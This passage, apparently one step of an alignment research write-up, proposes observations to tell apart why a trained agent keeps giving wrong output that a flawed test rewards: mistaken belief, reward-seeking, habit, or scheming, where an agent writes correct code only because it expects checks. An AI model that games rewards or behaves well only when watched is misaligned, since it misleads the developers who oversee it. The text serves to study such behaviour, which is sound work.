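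5. **Choose an observation that would tell them apart.** The developers convince the trained agent that a particular test is wrong and that they want a correct program, while the script continues to reward the wrong output. An agent with the mistaken belief should now write the correct program. A reward-seeker should keep giving the wrong output, and an agent acting out of habit probably will too. An honest offer of a perfect score for something that will get the agent withdrawn could then help to separate those two. An agent that wants power later might write the correct program because it expects the developers to check, so this result wouldn't rule out scheming. To look for that, they would need a case in which the agent has good reason to believe that nobody will check its work, and the more capable it is, the harder such a case will be to construct.
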